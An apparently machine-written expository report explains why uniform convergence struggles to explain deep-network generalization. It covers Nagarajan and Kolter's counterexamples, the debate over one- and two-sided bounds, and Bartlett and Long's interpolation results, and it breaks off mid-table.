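# Ways around the limits of uniform convergence in explaining why deep networks generalize

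## Risk, training error and uniform convergence

A model generalizes when it predicts about as well on new data as it did on the data that trained it. Statistical learning theorists try to prove that a model will generalize. Since work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971, their main tool has been uniform convergence, a guarantee that the error on the training data is close to the error on new data for every model in some class at once. Because the guarantee holds for the whole class, it covers whichever model the training procedure picks.

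Deep neural networks fit this theory badly. They often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples and can match the training data perfectly, yet they still predict well on new data. Theorists first hoped to repair the theory by choosing the class more cleverly, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, built examples in which even the best choice of class fails. This report covers ways around that result, starting with the definitions they need.

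### Risk and the generalization gap

In the task of sorting photographs into ten kinds of object, an example is a pair (x, y), a picture and its correct label. The theory assumes that the n examples in the training sample S are drawn independently from one unknown distribution D, which will also supply the new pictures. A hypothesis h is a function that assigns a label to every possible picture. A class H is a set of hypotheses, such as all the functions that one network can compute as its parameters (its weights) vary. A learning algorithm takes S and returns a single hypothesis, h_S. In deep learning the algorithm is nearly always a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on a few training examples at a time.

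A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Three quantities follow:

- the risk L_D(h), the expected loss of h on a fresh example from D;
- the empirical risk L_S(h), the average loss of h on the n training examples;
- the generalization gap, L_D(h) − L_S(h).

Under zero-one loss, the risk and the empirical risk are error rates. We can compute the empirical risk but not the risk, because D is unknown. A bound on the gap between them therefore lets us use the empirical risk to guarantee performance on new data. For an interpolating predictor, one with zero empirical risk, the gap equals the risk.

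Practitioners can estimate the risk more easily by testing on held-out examples. This works well, but a good test score doesn't show why the score was good, which is what a theory of generalization is meant to explain.

### One hypothesis, then a million

Suppose someone fixes h before seeing any data. The losses of h on the n examples are then independent random variables with mean L_D(h), and L_S(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays:

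P( |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.014, so the training error of this one hypothesis is within 1.4 percentage points of its risk. The same calculation justifies a held-out test set, because the trained model is fixed before the test examples are used.

Hoeffding's inequality does not justify trusting the training error of h_S. The algorithm chose h_S partly because it did well on S, which makes L_S(h_S) a biased estimate of the risk, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin point out in *Deep learning* (2021). In an extreme case, suppose the labels are coin flips and a million hypotheses each guess at random. Each has a risk of exactly 50%. On 10,000 examples, a typical hypothesis's empirical risk differs from 50% by about half a point, but the luckiest of the million will have an empirical risk of around 47.6%. An algorithm that picks the luckiest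 therefore has a gap of 2.4 points between risk and empirical risk, much larger than Hoeffding's inequality makes likely for a hypothesis fixed in advance.

The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here there is one bad event per hypothesis, namely that its empirical risk is off by more than ε, and each has probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). For a finite class of |H| hypotheses the total is at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving gives the formula that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives for finite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

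|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is a uniform convergence bound. It is two-sided because it controls the absolute value of the gap. A one-sided bound would only limit how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk.

For a million hypotheses, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 14.5 and 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.000875, whose square root is 0.030. So with 95% confidence, every one of the million training errors is within 3 percentage points of the corresponding risk, and if the chosen hypothesis gets 5% of the training examples wrong, its risk is at most 8%. Searching a million hypotheses instead of testing one raises the margin from 1.4 points to 3. A billion would raise it only to 3.5, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the class size. The bound is not especially loose, since the coin-flip guessers' training errors differ from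 their risk by as much as 2.4 points.

A tighter bound holds when the chosen hypothesis makes no training errors. A hypothesis with risk above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). Applying the union bound gives a risk of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, or under 0.2% in the example. The argument is one-sided because it only has to rule out high-risk hypotheses with no training errors and can ignore low-risk hypotheses with high training error.

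### Infinite classes: VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so |H| is infinite and the formula above is useless as it stands. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of hypotheses with the number of ways the class can label a finite set of points. This count treats two hypotheses as the same if they agree on every point in the set.

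For two labels, a class shatters a set of m points if its hypotheses produce all 2^m possible labellings. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension is useful because it bounds the number of labellings a class can produce. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, this is at most (en/V)^V for n points once n exceeds V. With V = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 10³⁴ labellings, far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible.

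The proof of the VC bound then follows the finite case, with one extra trick. It replaces the unknown risk with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n examples, after which only the labellings of 2n points matter and a union bound over them goes through. In the form Zhao gives, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( C (V ln(n/V) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a universal constant. This holds whatever the distribution D, which is both its strength and its weakness. Bartlett and colleagues note that for some distribution the largest gap in the class really is of order √(V/n), so no bound that must cover every distribution can do much better.

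Rademacher complexity adapts to the distribution at hand. Toss a fair coin for each training example and write σᵢ = +1 or −1 for the result. This splits the sample at random into two parts. Now ask how differently a single hypothesis can perform on the two:

R_n(H) = E[ sup over h in H of | (1/n) Σ σᵢ · loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) | ].

If no hypothesis can do much better on one random half of the training sample than on the other, the whole sample is probably a fair guide to new data. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard bound is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and risk of every hypothesis in the class differ by at most 2R_n(H) + √(ln(2/δ)/2n). In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) showed that R_n(H) can be estimated from a single sample and a single round of coin tosses (their definition includes an extra factor of 2). It is therefore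 an early data-dependent measure of capacity, but computing it requires optimizing over the whole class, which is hard for interesting classes.

If a class can fit any labelling of the sample, then for any coin tosses it contains a hypothesis that is wrong on every example with σᵢ = +1 and right on all the others. R_n(H) is then about 1/2 and the bound is about 1, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. A tighter proof could not bring the bound near zero, because Bartlett and colleagues also give a lower bound, under which the largest gap in the class averages at least R_n(H)/2 minus a term that vanishes as n grows, or about a quarter here. The class therefore contains hypotheses whose training error is far from their true error, and uniform convergence over it fails.

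### Why counting parameters fails

The crudest way to apply this to a network is to count its weights. A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32p) networks with p weights, so the class is finite and ln|H| is at most about 22p. For a network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, the finite-class formula bounds the difference between the error rate and the training error by about 19. This bound is useless because both errors lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1.

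VC dimension does not explain why networks with more weights than training examples generalize. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that the largest VC dimension attainable with W weights in L layers lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W for constants c and C. VC dimension therefore grows at least as fast as the number of weights, and depth increases it further. The VC bound is informative only when the number of examples n exceeds the VC dimension V, so it requires more examples than weights.

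Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, showed that even small networks run into this problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained on 55,000 images of 784 pixels each, so a first layer of only 72 units has over 56,000 weights, which is already too many. One network they trained had 471,000 weights and an error of 1.8% on test images. The best known upper bound on its VC dimension was 26 million, but even if the VC dimension were no larger than the number of weights, √(V/n) would be close to 3.

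A vacuous bound is not evidence that a model generalizes badly. A guarantee that covers every distribution requires finite VC dimension, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that an algorithm may generalize well on a particular distribution without such a guarantee. For a long time it also seemed possible that the number of weights was the wrong measure of capacity, and that real networks trained by SGD had much less capacity than their size suggested.

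### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave random labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and trained standard networks on them without changing the training settings. The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so training should have stalled if the networks had limited capacity.

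It did not. The table gives accuracies in percent for training without explicit regularizers such as weight decay, which favours smaller weights.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

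All three networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. On random labels, they memorized nearly all the training data, but their accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

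Regularizers mattered less than expected. The classical case for them comes from structural risk minimization, which balances fit to the data against the capacity of the class. Yet Inception reached 89.05% on true labels with data augmentation and weight decay, only about three points more than without them. Most networks could still fit random labels with weight decay on, though AlexNet could not.

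Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to memorize any outputs for n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The construction projects the inputs to distinct points on a line and puts one hidden unit's threshold just before each point. Each unit outputs zero at all earlier points, so one can set the output weights in order along the line, choosing each to give the right value at its unit's point without changing the values at earlier points.

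The experiment rules out the capacity of the whole class as an explanation of generalization, whether one measures it by VC dimension or by Rademacher complexity. Any valid bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture, the number of weights and the sample size has the same value for true and random labels, because none of those things changed. The gap on random labels was about 90 points, so the bound must be at least about 0.9, which makes it nearly vacuous for the true labels as well.

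Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random-label experiment also counts against the idea that SGD can reach only a simple class of hypotheses. If that were so, uniform convergence would hold over that class, and the high risk on random labels would have shown up as high training error. The argument seems right, but it concerns everything SGD can reach on any labelling. SGD might still stay within a much smaller set when the labels are the true ones. The natural next step was to discard every hypothesis that the algorithm never picks on the distribution of interest and apply uniform convergence to the rest, but Nagarajan and Kolter showed that this can fail.

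There are three ways around the obstacle. The first measures capacity on the training data, so that the same network can receive a small bound on natural labels and a large one on random labels. The second lets the bound depend on the training sample in ways other than through the learned hypothesis. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) lists this among the ways to get past Nagarajan and Kolter's result. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) proposed the third, which applies uniform convergence to a better-behaved surrogate predictor and separately bounds the difference in risk between the surrogate and the learned predictor.

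## How uniform convergence fails for a classifier that generalizes

After the random-label experiment, theorists applied uniform convergence to smaller classes of networks. They usually defined these classes by limiting the size of the weights or how far they move from their random initial values, hoping that SGD stays within such limits on natural data. Nagarajan and Kolter measured how the resulting bounds change as the training set grows, then proved that in some problems no choice of class gives a useful two-sided bound, even though the algorithm generalizes almost perfectly.

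### Bounds that grow with the data

More training data lowers the test error, so a bound that explains the test error should fall too. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST with fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They trained each network with SGD on one example at a time and stopped when it classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. The margin is the output for the correct digit minus the largest output for any other digit. The shared stopping rule made networks trained on different amounts of data comparable.

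They evaluated two well-known bounds, one by Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky from 2017 and one by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues from 2018. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for depth and width, both have the form

(input size × product of spectral norms × distance from initialization) / (margin × √n).

The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The distance measures how far training moved the weights, relative to the spectral norms.

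The √n in the denominator should make these bounds shrink as n grows. In the experiments, however, the product of spectral norms grew about as fast as n, and the plain distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The test error fell as about n^−0.43, while the bounds rose as about n^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third and makes the bounds more than six times larger. Bounds based on the number of weights are enormous, but they fall as 1/√n.

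The size of the effect depends on the training settings:

| Network and training | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, one example per step | n^−0.43 | n^0.68 |
| 32 examples per step | n^−0.44 | n^−0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.35 | n^−0.07 |

With larger batches or a shallow network, the bounds fell as the training set grew, but more slowly than the test error. Changing the width did not stop the bounds from growing with the training set size n. They grew as n^0.94 at width 128 and n^0.79 at width 2,000. On 16,384 examples, smaller batches gave slightly lower test error but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100.

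Measuring distance from a better centre than the initialization would not solve the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same initialization on independent samples, and the distance between the two solutions also grew with n. Yet all the networks they tested on the straight line between the two solutions had the same test error. SGD seems to end up in a large region of equally good networks, and a bound that depends on the region's size grows as the region does.

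These measurements are evidence only against particular bounds. Someone might still find a class that better describes the networks SGD returns, so Nagarajan and Kolter considered the best possible class.

### The smallest class for an algorithm

For a given distribution and learning algorithm, let h_S be the hypothesis that the algorithm returns when trained on sample S. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may fail on samples with total probability up to δ, so let G be any set of samples with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound only has to cover the hypotheses h_S for S in G, so these form the smallest hypothesis class to which we can apply it.

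Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound, ε_unif-alg, as the smallest ε for which some choice of G satisfies

|L_D(h_S) − L_T(h_S)| ≤ ε for all samples S and T in G.

Here S is the sample that trained the hypothesis and T is any sample we might evaluate it on. Any other two-sided uniform convergence bound for the algorithm is at least as large as ε_unif-alg. The generalization error ε_gen, by contrast, is the smallest ε for which L_D(h_S) − L_S(h_S) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition pairs each hypothesis only with its own training sample.

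The problem comes from pairs in which T differs from S. For one fixed hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality shows that very few samples give a misleading empirical risk, so we could leave them all out of G. But each hypothesis has its own misleading samples, and G has to exclude those of every hypothesis. We can't do that if together they make up most of the possible samples.

Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate this with an artificial learner. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero. The learner returns a classifier that labels every point correctly except the mirror images −x of the inputs x in its training sample S. The classifier's risk is zero, because a finite set of points has probability zero. But it misclassifies every example in the mirrored sample S′, which contains −x, correctly labelled, for each x in S. Since the Gaussian is symmetric, S′ is just as likely a sample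 as S.

We can leave out S′ for a single S without losing any probability, but doing so for every S would leave out every sample, because each sample is the mirror image of another. To avoid containing both members of any mirrored pair, G would have to omit at least one sample from each pair, and so at least half of the probability. If δ is below 1/2, G therefore contains both members of some pair, and for that pair the gap is |0 − 1| = 1. This is the largest possible gap, so uniform convergence fails as badly as it can, even though every hypothesis in the class has zero risk.

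### A linear classifier with a million noise coordinates

Gradient descent can produce the same effect in a linear classifier. In Nagarajan and Kolter's main example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z does not depend on the label. Its d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 32/d, so the squared length of z is close to 32.

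The classifier predicts the sign of its output, so it is right when its score, y times the output, is positive. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example to increase the score, which adds y times the input to the weights. After n examples, the signal weights are w₁ = 2nu, which point in exactly the right direction, and the noise weights are w₂ = Σ yᵢzᵢ, a sum of random vectors.

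On any example, the signal contributes y(2nu)·(2yu) = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to the score, and the noise contributes y(w₂·z). On a new example, the noise term has mean zero. If n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, the squared length of w₂ is about 32 × 1,000 = 32,000, so the noise term's variance is about 32,000 × 32/1,000,000, or about 1. The score therefore has mean 4 and standard deviation about 1, and the classifier gets about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong.

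A training example scores higher because its own noise vector is one of the terms in w₂. That term adds ‖zᵢ‖², or about 32, to the score, and the other 999 terms again add about 0 ± 1. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.

Now reverse the noise in every training example, replacing z with −z, and keep the signal and the label. The example's own noise now contributes −32:

| Example | Signal | Own noise term | Remaining noise | Score |
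|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Training example with noise reversed | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier gets all 1,000 altered examples wrong. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the altered sample S′ is as likely as S, so the argument about pairs applies again. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of samples S lie outside G, and at most another 5% have an S′ outside G. The classifier h_S almost always has low risk and gets all of S′ wrong. So for about 90% of samples or more, both S and S′ are in G and the gap is |0.00004 − 1|, or almost 1.

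The general theorem covers any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4. If d is at least of order both n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε), then ε_gen is at most ε while ε_unif-alg is at least 1 − ε. The constants in the published proof would require more than ten million noise coordinates for n = 1,000, but the direct calculation above shows that a million is enough.

The example also reproduces what happened on MNIST. The weight vector has length about 6√n, and the standard Rademacher bound for linear classifiers is proportional to that length divided by the product of the margin and √n. The two factors of √n cancel, so the bound does not shrink with more data. A more refined description of the weights would not help either. The hypotheses in the pruned class differ only in their noise weights. They all have the correct signal weights, and nearly all have very low risk, but ε_unif-alg is still almost 1.

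Letting the bound vary from one hypothesis to another, for example with the length of the weight vector, does not help either. A bound for h_S that holds on every sample in G must also hold on S′, so it is close to 1 for most S. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the theorem to the margin-based losses that theorists often use in place of the zero-one loss.

The example is artificial in that the two classes move closer together as n grows, because u has length 1/√n. If n rises to 10,000 while d stays at a million, the standard deviation of the noise rises to 3.2 and the error rate to about 11%. Nagarajan and Kolter call this a minor artefact. They outline a variant in which the algorithm must also estimate the boundary between the signals, and the test error then falls with n as long as d remains much larger than n. If d is fixed, uniform convergence works again once n is far above d, because the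 VC dimension of linear classifiers is about the number of coordinates. The theorem therefore concerns problems with many more parameters than examples, which is also the usual setting for deep networks.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved a similar theorem with fewer noise coordinates for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which only the output weights change during training. In this theorem, d grows only like the logarithm of n.

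### Two spheres and a ReLU network

To see whether ordinary training has the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter designed a task without separate noise coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1, both centred at the origin. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, using SGD with a batch size of 64. They again stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

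As the number of training examples n grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. Moving every training point straight onto the other sphere and switching its label gives a second sample that is as likely as the original. The network got every point in this second sample wrong, even with about 60,000 points, although nobody had trained it to.

The geometry suggests why the classifier mislabels copies of its training points that are moved to the other sphere. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions are usually about 1.4 apart, whereas a training point and its copy on the other sphere are only 0.1 apart. So there is normally no training example of the other class close enough to a training point to keep the boundary between the spheres there. Pictures of the learned boundary show it bulging around the training points, far enough to include the nearest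 point on the other sphere. Around new points, the boundary usually runs between the spheres, so the test error is low.

This evidence is weaker than the linear theorem because it comes from trained networks instead of a proof, and it depends on the settings. When the outer sphere has radius 2, SGD classifies both the test data and the altered sample perfectly, so the argument gives no lower bound. The effect also weakens when the training set becomes too large relative to the network's width or the input dimension. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the boundary may still be irregular when the spheres are far apart, and that moving the spheres closer to its bulges could expose this. But moving them would change the distribution, and they offer the idea only as an informal argument about bounds that must hold for many distributions.

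### Simple overall, irregular near the training points

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks trained by SGD behave similarly. On this view, the learned boundary is simple at a large scale, which explains the low test error, but it has many small fluctuations whose positions depend on the training sample. These fluctuations occupy low-probability regions and barely affect the risk, but they can still make the network fail on another equally likely sample.

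They make the conjecture more concrete for very wide networks, which under some conditions behave like linear models on a large set of random features φ(x). The learned weights would then split into w₁ + w₂. The part w₁·φ(x) would determine the label of most new inputs, and w₂·φ(x) would be noise that training picked up from the particular sample. Uniform convergence might work for w₁ alone. This could explain why other researchers obtained much better bounds for networks they had compressed or randomized, since either change may suppress w₂.

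In the linear example, deleting w₂ leaves an accurate classifier with few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this bound does not explain why the original classifier generalizes, and their theorem shows that two-sided uniform convergence cannot extend the bound to the original. Negrea and colleagues proposed their surrogate method in response.

The evidence that the conjecture holds for real images is indirect. Both altered samples rely on an exact symmetry of the data, and handwritten digits have no obvious equivalent. Nagarajan and Kolter also compared average margins on training and test data. In the linear example, these are about 36 and 4. For networks trained on MNIST, the difference was well below 10 for large n and shrank as about n^−0.33, so these networks only partly resemble the linear example. Nagarajan and Kolter used the small difference to reject a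 simpler explanation for the growing bounds, in which the output has tall bumps at the training points but the boundary stays smooth.

### Two-sided and one-sided bounds

In each of these examples, uniform convergence fails because a classifier with risk close to 0 has an empirical risk of 1 on some sample S′. A guarantee of good performance has to exclude the opposite case, in which a classifier has low empirical risk on the training sample but high risk. Bartlett and Long (2020) made this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. In their view, the example shows that uniform convergence can't guarantee that an algorithm has poor accuracy, which is rarely what anyone wants to guarantee.

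Nagarajan and Kolter's argument cannot be made one-sided. Empirical risk L_T(h) is never negative, so if every hypothesis in the class has risk L_D(h) at most ε, then L_D(h) − L_T(h) is at most ε on any sample T. In the linear example, a one-sided bound over the pruned class would be about 0.00004.

The objection is correct, but it does not explain generalization. The one-sided bound is small because every hypothesis in the class has low risk, which is what the theory was supposed to prove. A useful one-sided argument would have to establish the bound another way. Some classical arguments are one-sided, including the finite-class bound for hypotheses with no training errors, but the version for infinite classes depends on the VC dimension and is vacuous with 1,000 examples and a million coordinates.

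Nagarajan and Kolter had already acknowledged in 2019 that their proof needs two-sided bounds. They replied that existing techniques are two-sided in effect, even when theorists state only the half they need. This is clearest for Rademacher complexity and similar measures, which control the absolute gap. PAC-Bayes bounds are a harder case because theorists usually present them as one-sided. They concern a randomized predictor that draws its hypothesis from a distribution Q, the posterior. A second distribution P, the prior, must be fixed before seeing the data. The underlying inequality is

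kl(average empirical risk ‖ average risk) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P, and kl measures how far apart two error rates are, so the left side is large when the rates differ greatly in either direction. For a fixed Q, the right side is the same for every sample of size n. If Q behaves like the learned classifier, its average empirical risk on S′ is close to 1 while its average risk is close to 0. KL(Q‖P) must then be large enough for the inequality to hold on S′, and it is just as large when the sample is S.

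To obtain a bound for a single network, theorists often centre Q on that network and add terms for the difference between the network and its randomized version. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, in the linear example, any bound of this kind is at least about e^(−3/2), or 0.22. An error rate of 22% is well below the 50% of random guessing, so this theorem does not prove their claim that such guarantees are nearly vacuous. The bound would still be thousands of times larger than the true risk. They prove a similar result for a second common method, based on margins, and suspect without proof that all other methods have the same limitation. Their reply does not cover bounds on the randomized predictor itself.

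In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) kept both the two-sided wording and the reply about PAC-Bayes. He also repeated the caveat that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

Other authors do not always mention these limits. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) says the 2019 paper argued that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) cites the 2019 paper for "formal limits of uniform-convergence explanations" and for bounds that can get worse with more data.

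Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, agree with Bartlett and Long and explain where each side of the bound matters. Suppose an algorithm returns the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk in a class. To show that this hypothesis is nearly as good as the best one, h*, we need to know that the empirical risk of h* is not much higher than its true risk. Hoeffding's inequality is enough for that because h* is fixed in advance. For all the other hypotheses, we only need to know that their empirical risk is not much lower than their true risk.

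Controlling both sides for the whole class may therefore be wasteful. Ebtekar and colleagues note that with Rademacher complexity the one-sided bound is better only by a small constant, while some other methods control one side much more tightly than the other. Those methods weaken the reply that existing tools are all effectively two-sided, but they do not show that a one-sided tool can explain the linear example.

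One-sided uniform convergence can also fail when learning is possible. Ebtekar and colleagues list such problems in multiclass classification and in estimating a mean from incomplete data. They also prove a conjecture by Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro that one-sided uniform convergence fails for a class of linear predictors with bounded norm. The classes in these problems contain hypotheses with high risk and much lower empirical risk, which can't happen in a class where every risk is small. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unclear whether uniform convergence can explain why practical neural networks avoid overfitting.

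## What a generalization bound must be allowed to depend on

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument applies to two-sided bounds that use the training sample only through the learned hypothesis. Bartlett and Long later proved a similar result for one-sided bounds on regression with noisy labels, so dropping one side of the bound is not always enough. A bound may need information that is not in the hypothesis, such as the training sample itself, the learning algorithm, or some knowledge of the data distribution. Each addition makes tighter bounds possible, but most have known limits.

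### Sorting bounds by their inputs

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis sorted the existing bounds in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* by what the capacity may depend on and what the proof assumes about the algorithm. The VC dimension depends only on the class. Rademacher complexity can depend on the training sample as well. Norm-based bounds depend on the learned hypothesis, and stability bounds depend on how much the algorithm's output changes when one training example changes. Valle-Pérez and Louis left out bounds that depend on the distribution D, because they wanted quantities that one can derive from the sample. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, included them. Together the two schemes give this order:

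| Inputs to the bound | Example | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and sample size | Bounds based on the size of the weights | Stays above a constant in some regression problems where the excess risk vanishes |
| Hypothesis and sample | Margin bounds | Off by at least about 1/8 for some algorithms and distributions, if n is at most half the VC dimension |
| Algorithm and sample | Stability bounds | Off by at least 1/4 on some distributions, for algorithms that favour certain functions |
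| Algorithm, sample and assumptions about D | Bounds for a stated family of distributions | No general limit |

A bound can ignore any of its inputs, so each row also covers the bounds in the rows above it.

A bound that depends on more quantities can follow the data more closely. For hypotheses with no training errors, a VC bound falls roughly as 1/n on every dataset, whereas measured test errors usually fall more slowly, as a power of n that varies between datasets. Valle-Pérez and Louis repeat an explanation by Olivier Bousquet and colleagues that the worst distribution for a hypothesis class can change with the sample size, so a bound that covers all distributions follows the upper edge of many learning curves. That edge can have a different shape from any single curve.

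Valle-Pérez and Louis also list four ways around Nagarajan and Kolter's result. A bound can depend further on the sample, use a surrogate predictor, or be one-sided, and a bound of the kind Nagarajan and Kolter criticized may still be tight on other distributions. A bound designed for hypotheses with zero training error can avoid the result in two of these ways, because it is one-sided and covers only the hypotheses that fit the sample. In the linear example, h_S misclassifies all of the reversed sample S′, so when the sample is S′ such a bound does not apply to h_S and the contradiction disappears. The proof has to use the zero training error from the start, because setting the empirical risk to zero in a general two-sided bound does not avoid the contradiction.

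### Redrawing the labels at the training inputs

Deep networks can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict nearly as well as possible, which theorists call benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues give a short argument that no bound that ignores the input distribution can explain this.

Suppose each label is y = f*(x) + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. The best predictor is f*, with risk σ². A predictor's excess risk is its risk minus σ².

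Standard bounds based on the size of a network's weights hold for any inputs, because their proofs replace the average over inputs with the worst case. They therefore also hold in a different problem, called fixed design, in which the test inputs are the n training inputs and only the labels are new. In that problem the excess risk of a predictor f is

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ))².

An interpolating predictor has f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, so each term is the square of the noise in one training label, and the average is about σ². Since a single value of the bound must hold for the excess risk in both problems, that value is at least σ² on average, however large n becomes and however well the predictor does on new inputs.

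The same reasoning applies to classification. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, the best classifier has an error rate of 10%. An interpolating classifier predicts the training label at each training input, and a redrawn label differs from the training label with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. A bound that also holds for redrawn labels therefore can't fall below 18%, even for a classifier that gets only slightly more than 10% of new examples wrong.

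The fixed-design argument requires label noise. If the labels are an exact function of the inputs and the class contains that function, the simplest interpolating predictor is no more complex than that function, and classical bounds on its risk go to zero as n grows. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example has no label noise, so the fixed-design argument does not apply to it, and the example shows a different kind of failure.

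### Two distributions that produce the same interpolant

Bartlett and Long developed the comparison with fixed design into a theorem about every bound computed from the hypothesis, the sample size n and the failure probability δ, however it is proved. They studied the least-norm interpolant in linear regression, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to it.

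A bound in their sense is a function ε(h, n, δ) that satisfies two conditions. The first, validity, requires that for every distribution of unit scale (roughly, one with tails no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian), the excess risk of h_S is at most ε(h_S, n, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The second, which they call bounded antimonotonicity, limits how much the bound can worsen when the same hypothesis comes from more data. If n grows by a factor of at most two, the bound may grow by at most a constant factor c. Any bound that falls with n for a fixed h satisfies this with c = 1.

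Bartlett and Long prove that every such bound fails on some ordinary distributions with Gaussian inputs. For these distributions, the excess risk of the least-norm interpolant is at most a constant times 1/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. Yet for most sample sizes, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof starts from a distribution on which interpolation is harmless. The inputs vary noticeably in one direction and very slightly in about n² others, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ² = 1/81. Because there are so many weak directions, the interpolant can fit the noise with little effect on its predictions.

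Next comes a harmful distribution. Draw 2n inputs from the harmless one, then let the new distribution choose uniformly among those 2n inputs, with fresh noise in the label each time. For n = 1,000 there are 2,000 possible inputs. Now draw a sample of about 1,386 examples, which is 2 ln 2 times n. (The exact number is random, with a Poisson distribution, which makes the counts for different inputs independent.) Each input appears 0.693 times on average and is missing with probability e^(−0.693) = 1/2. The sample therefore has about 1,000 distinct inputs:

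| Times an input appears in the sample | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 |
| Once | 693 |
| Twice | 240 |
| Three times or more | 67 |

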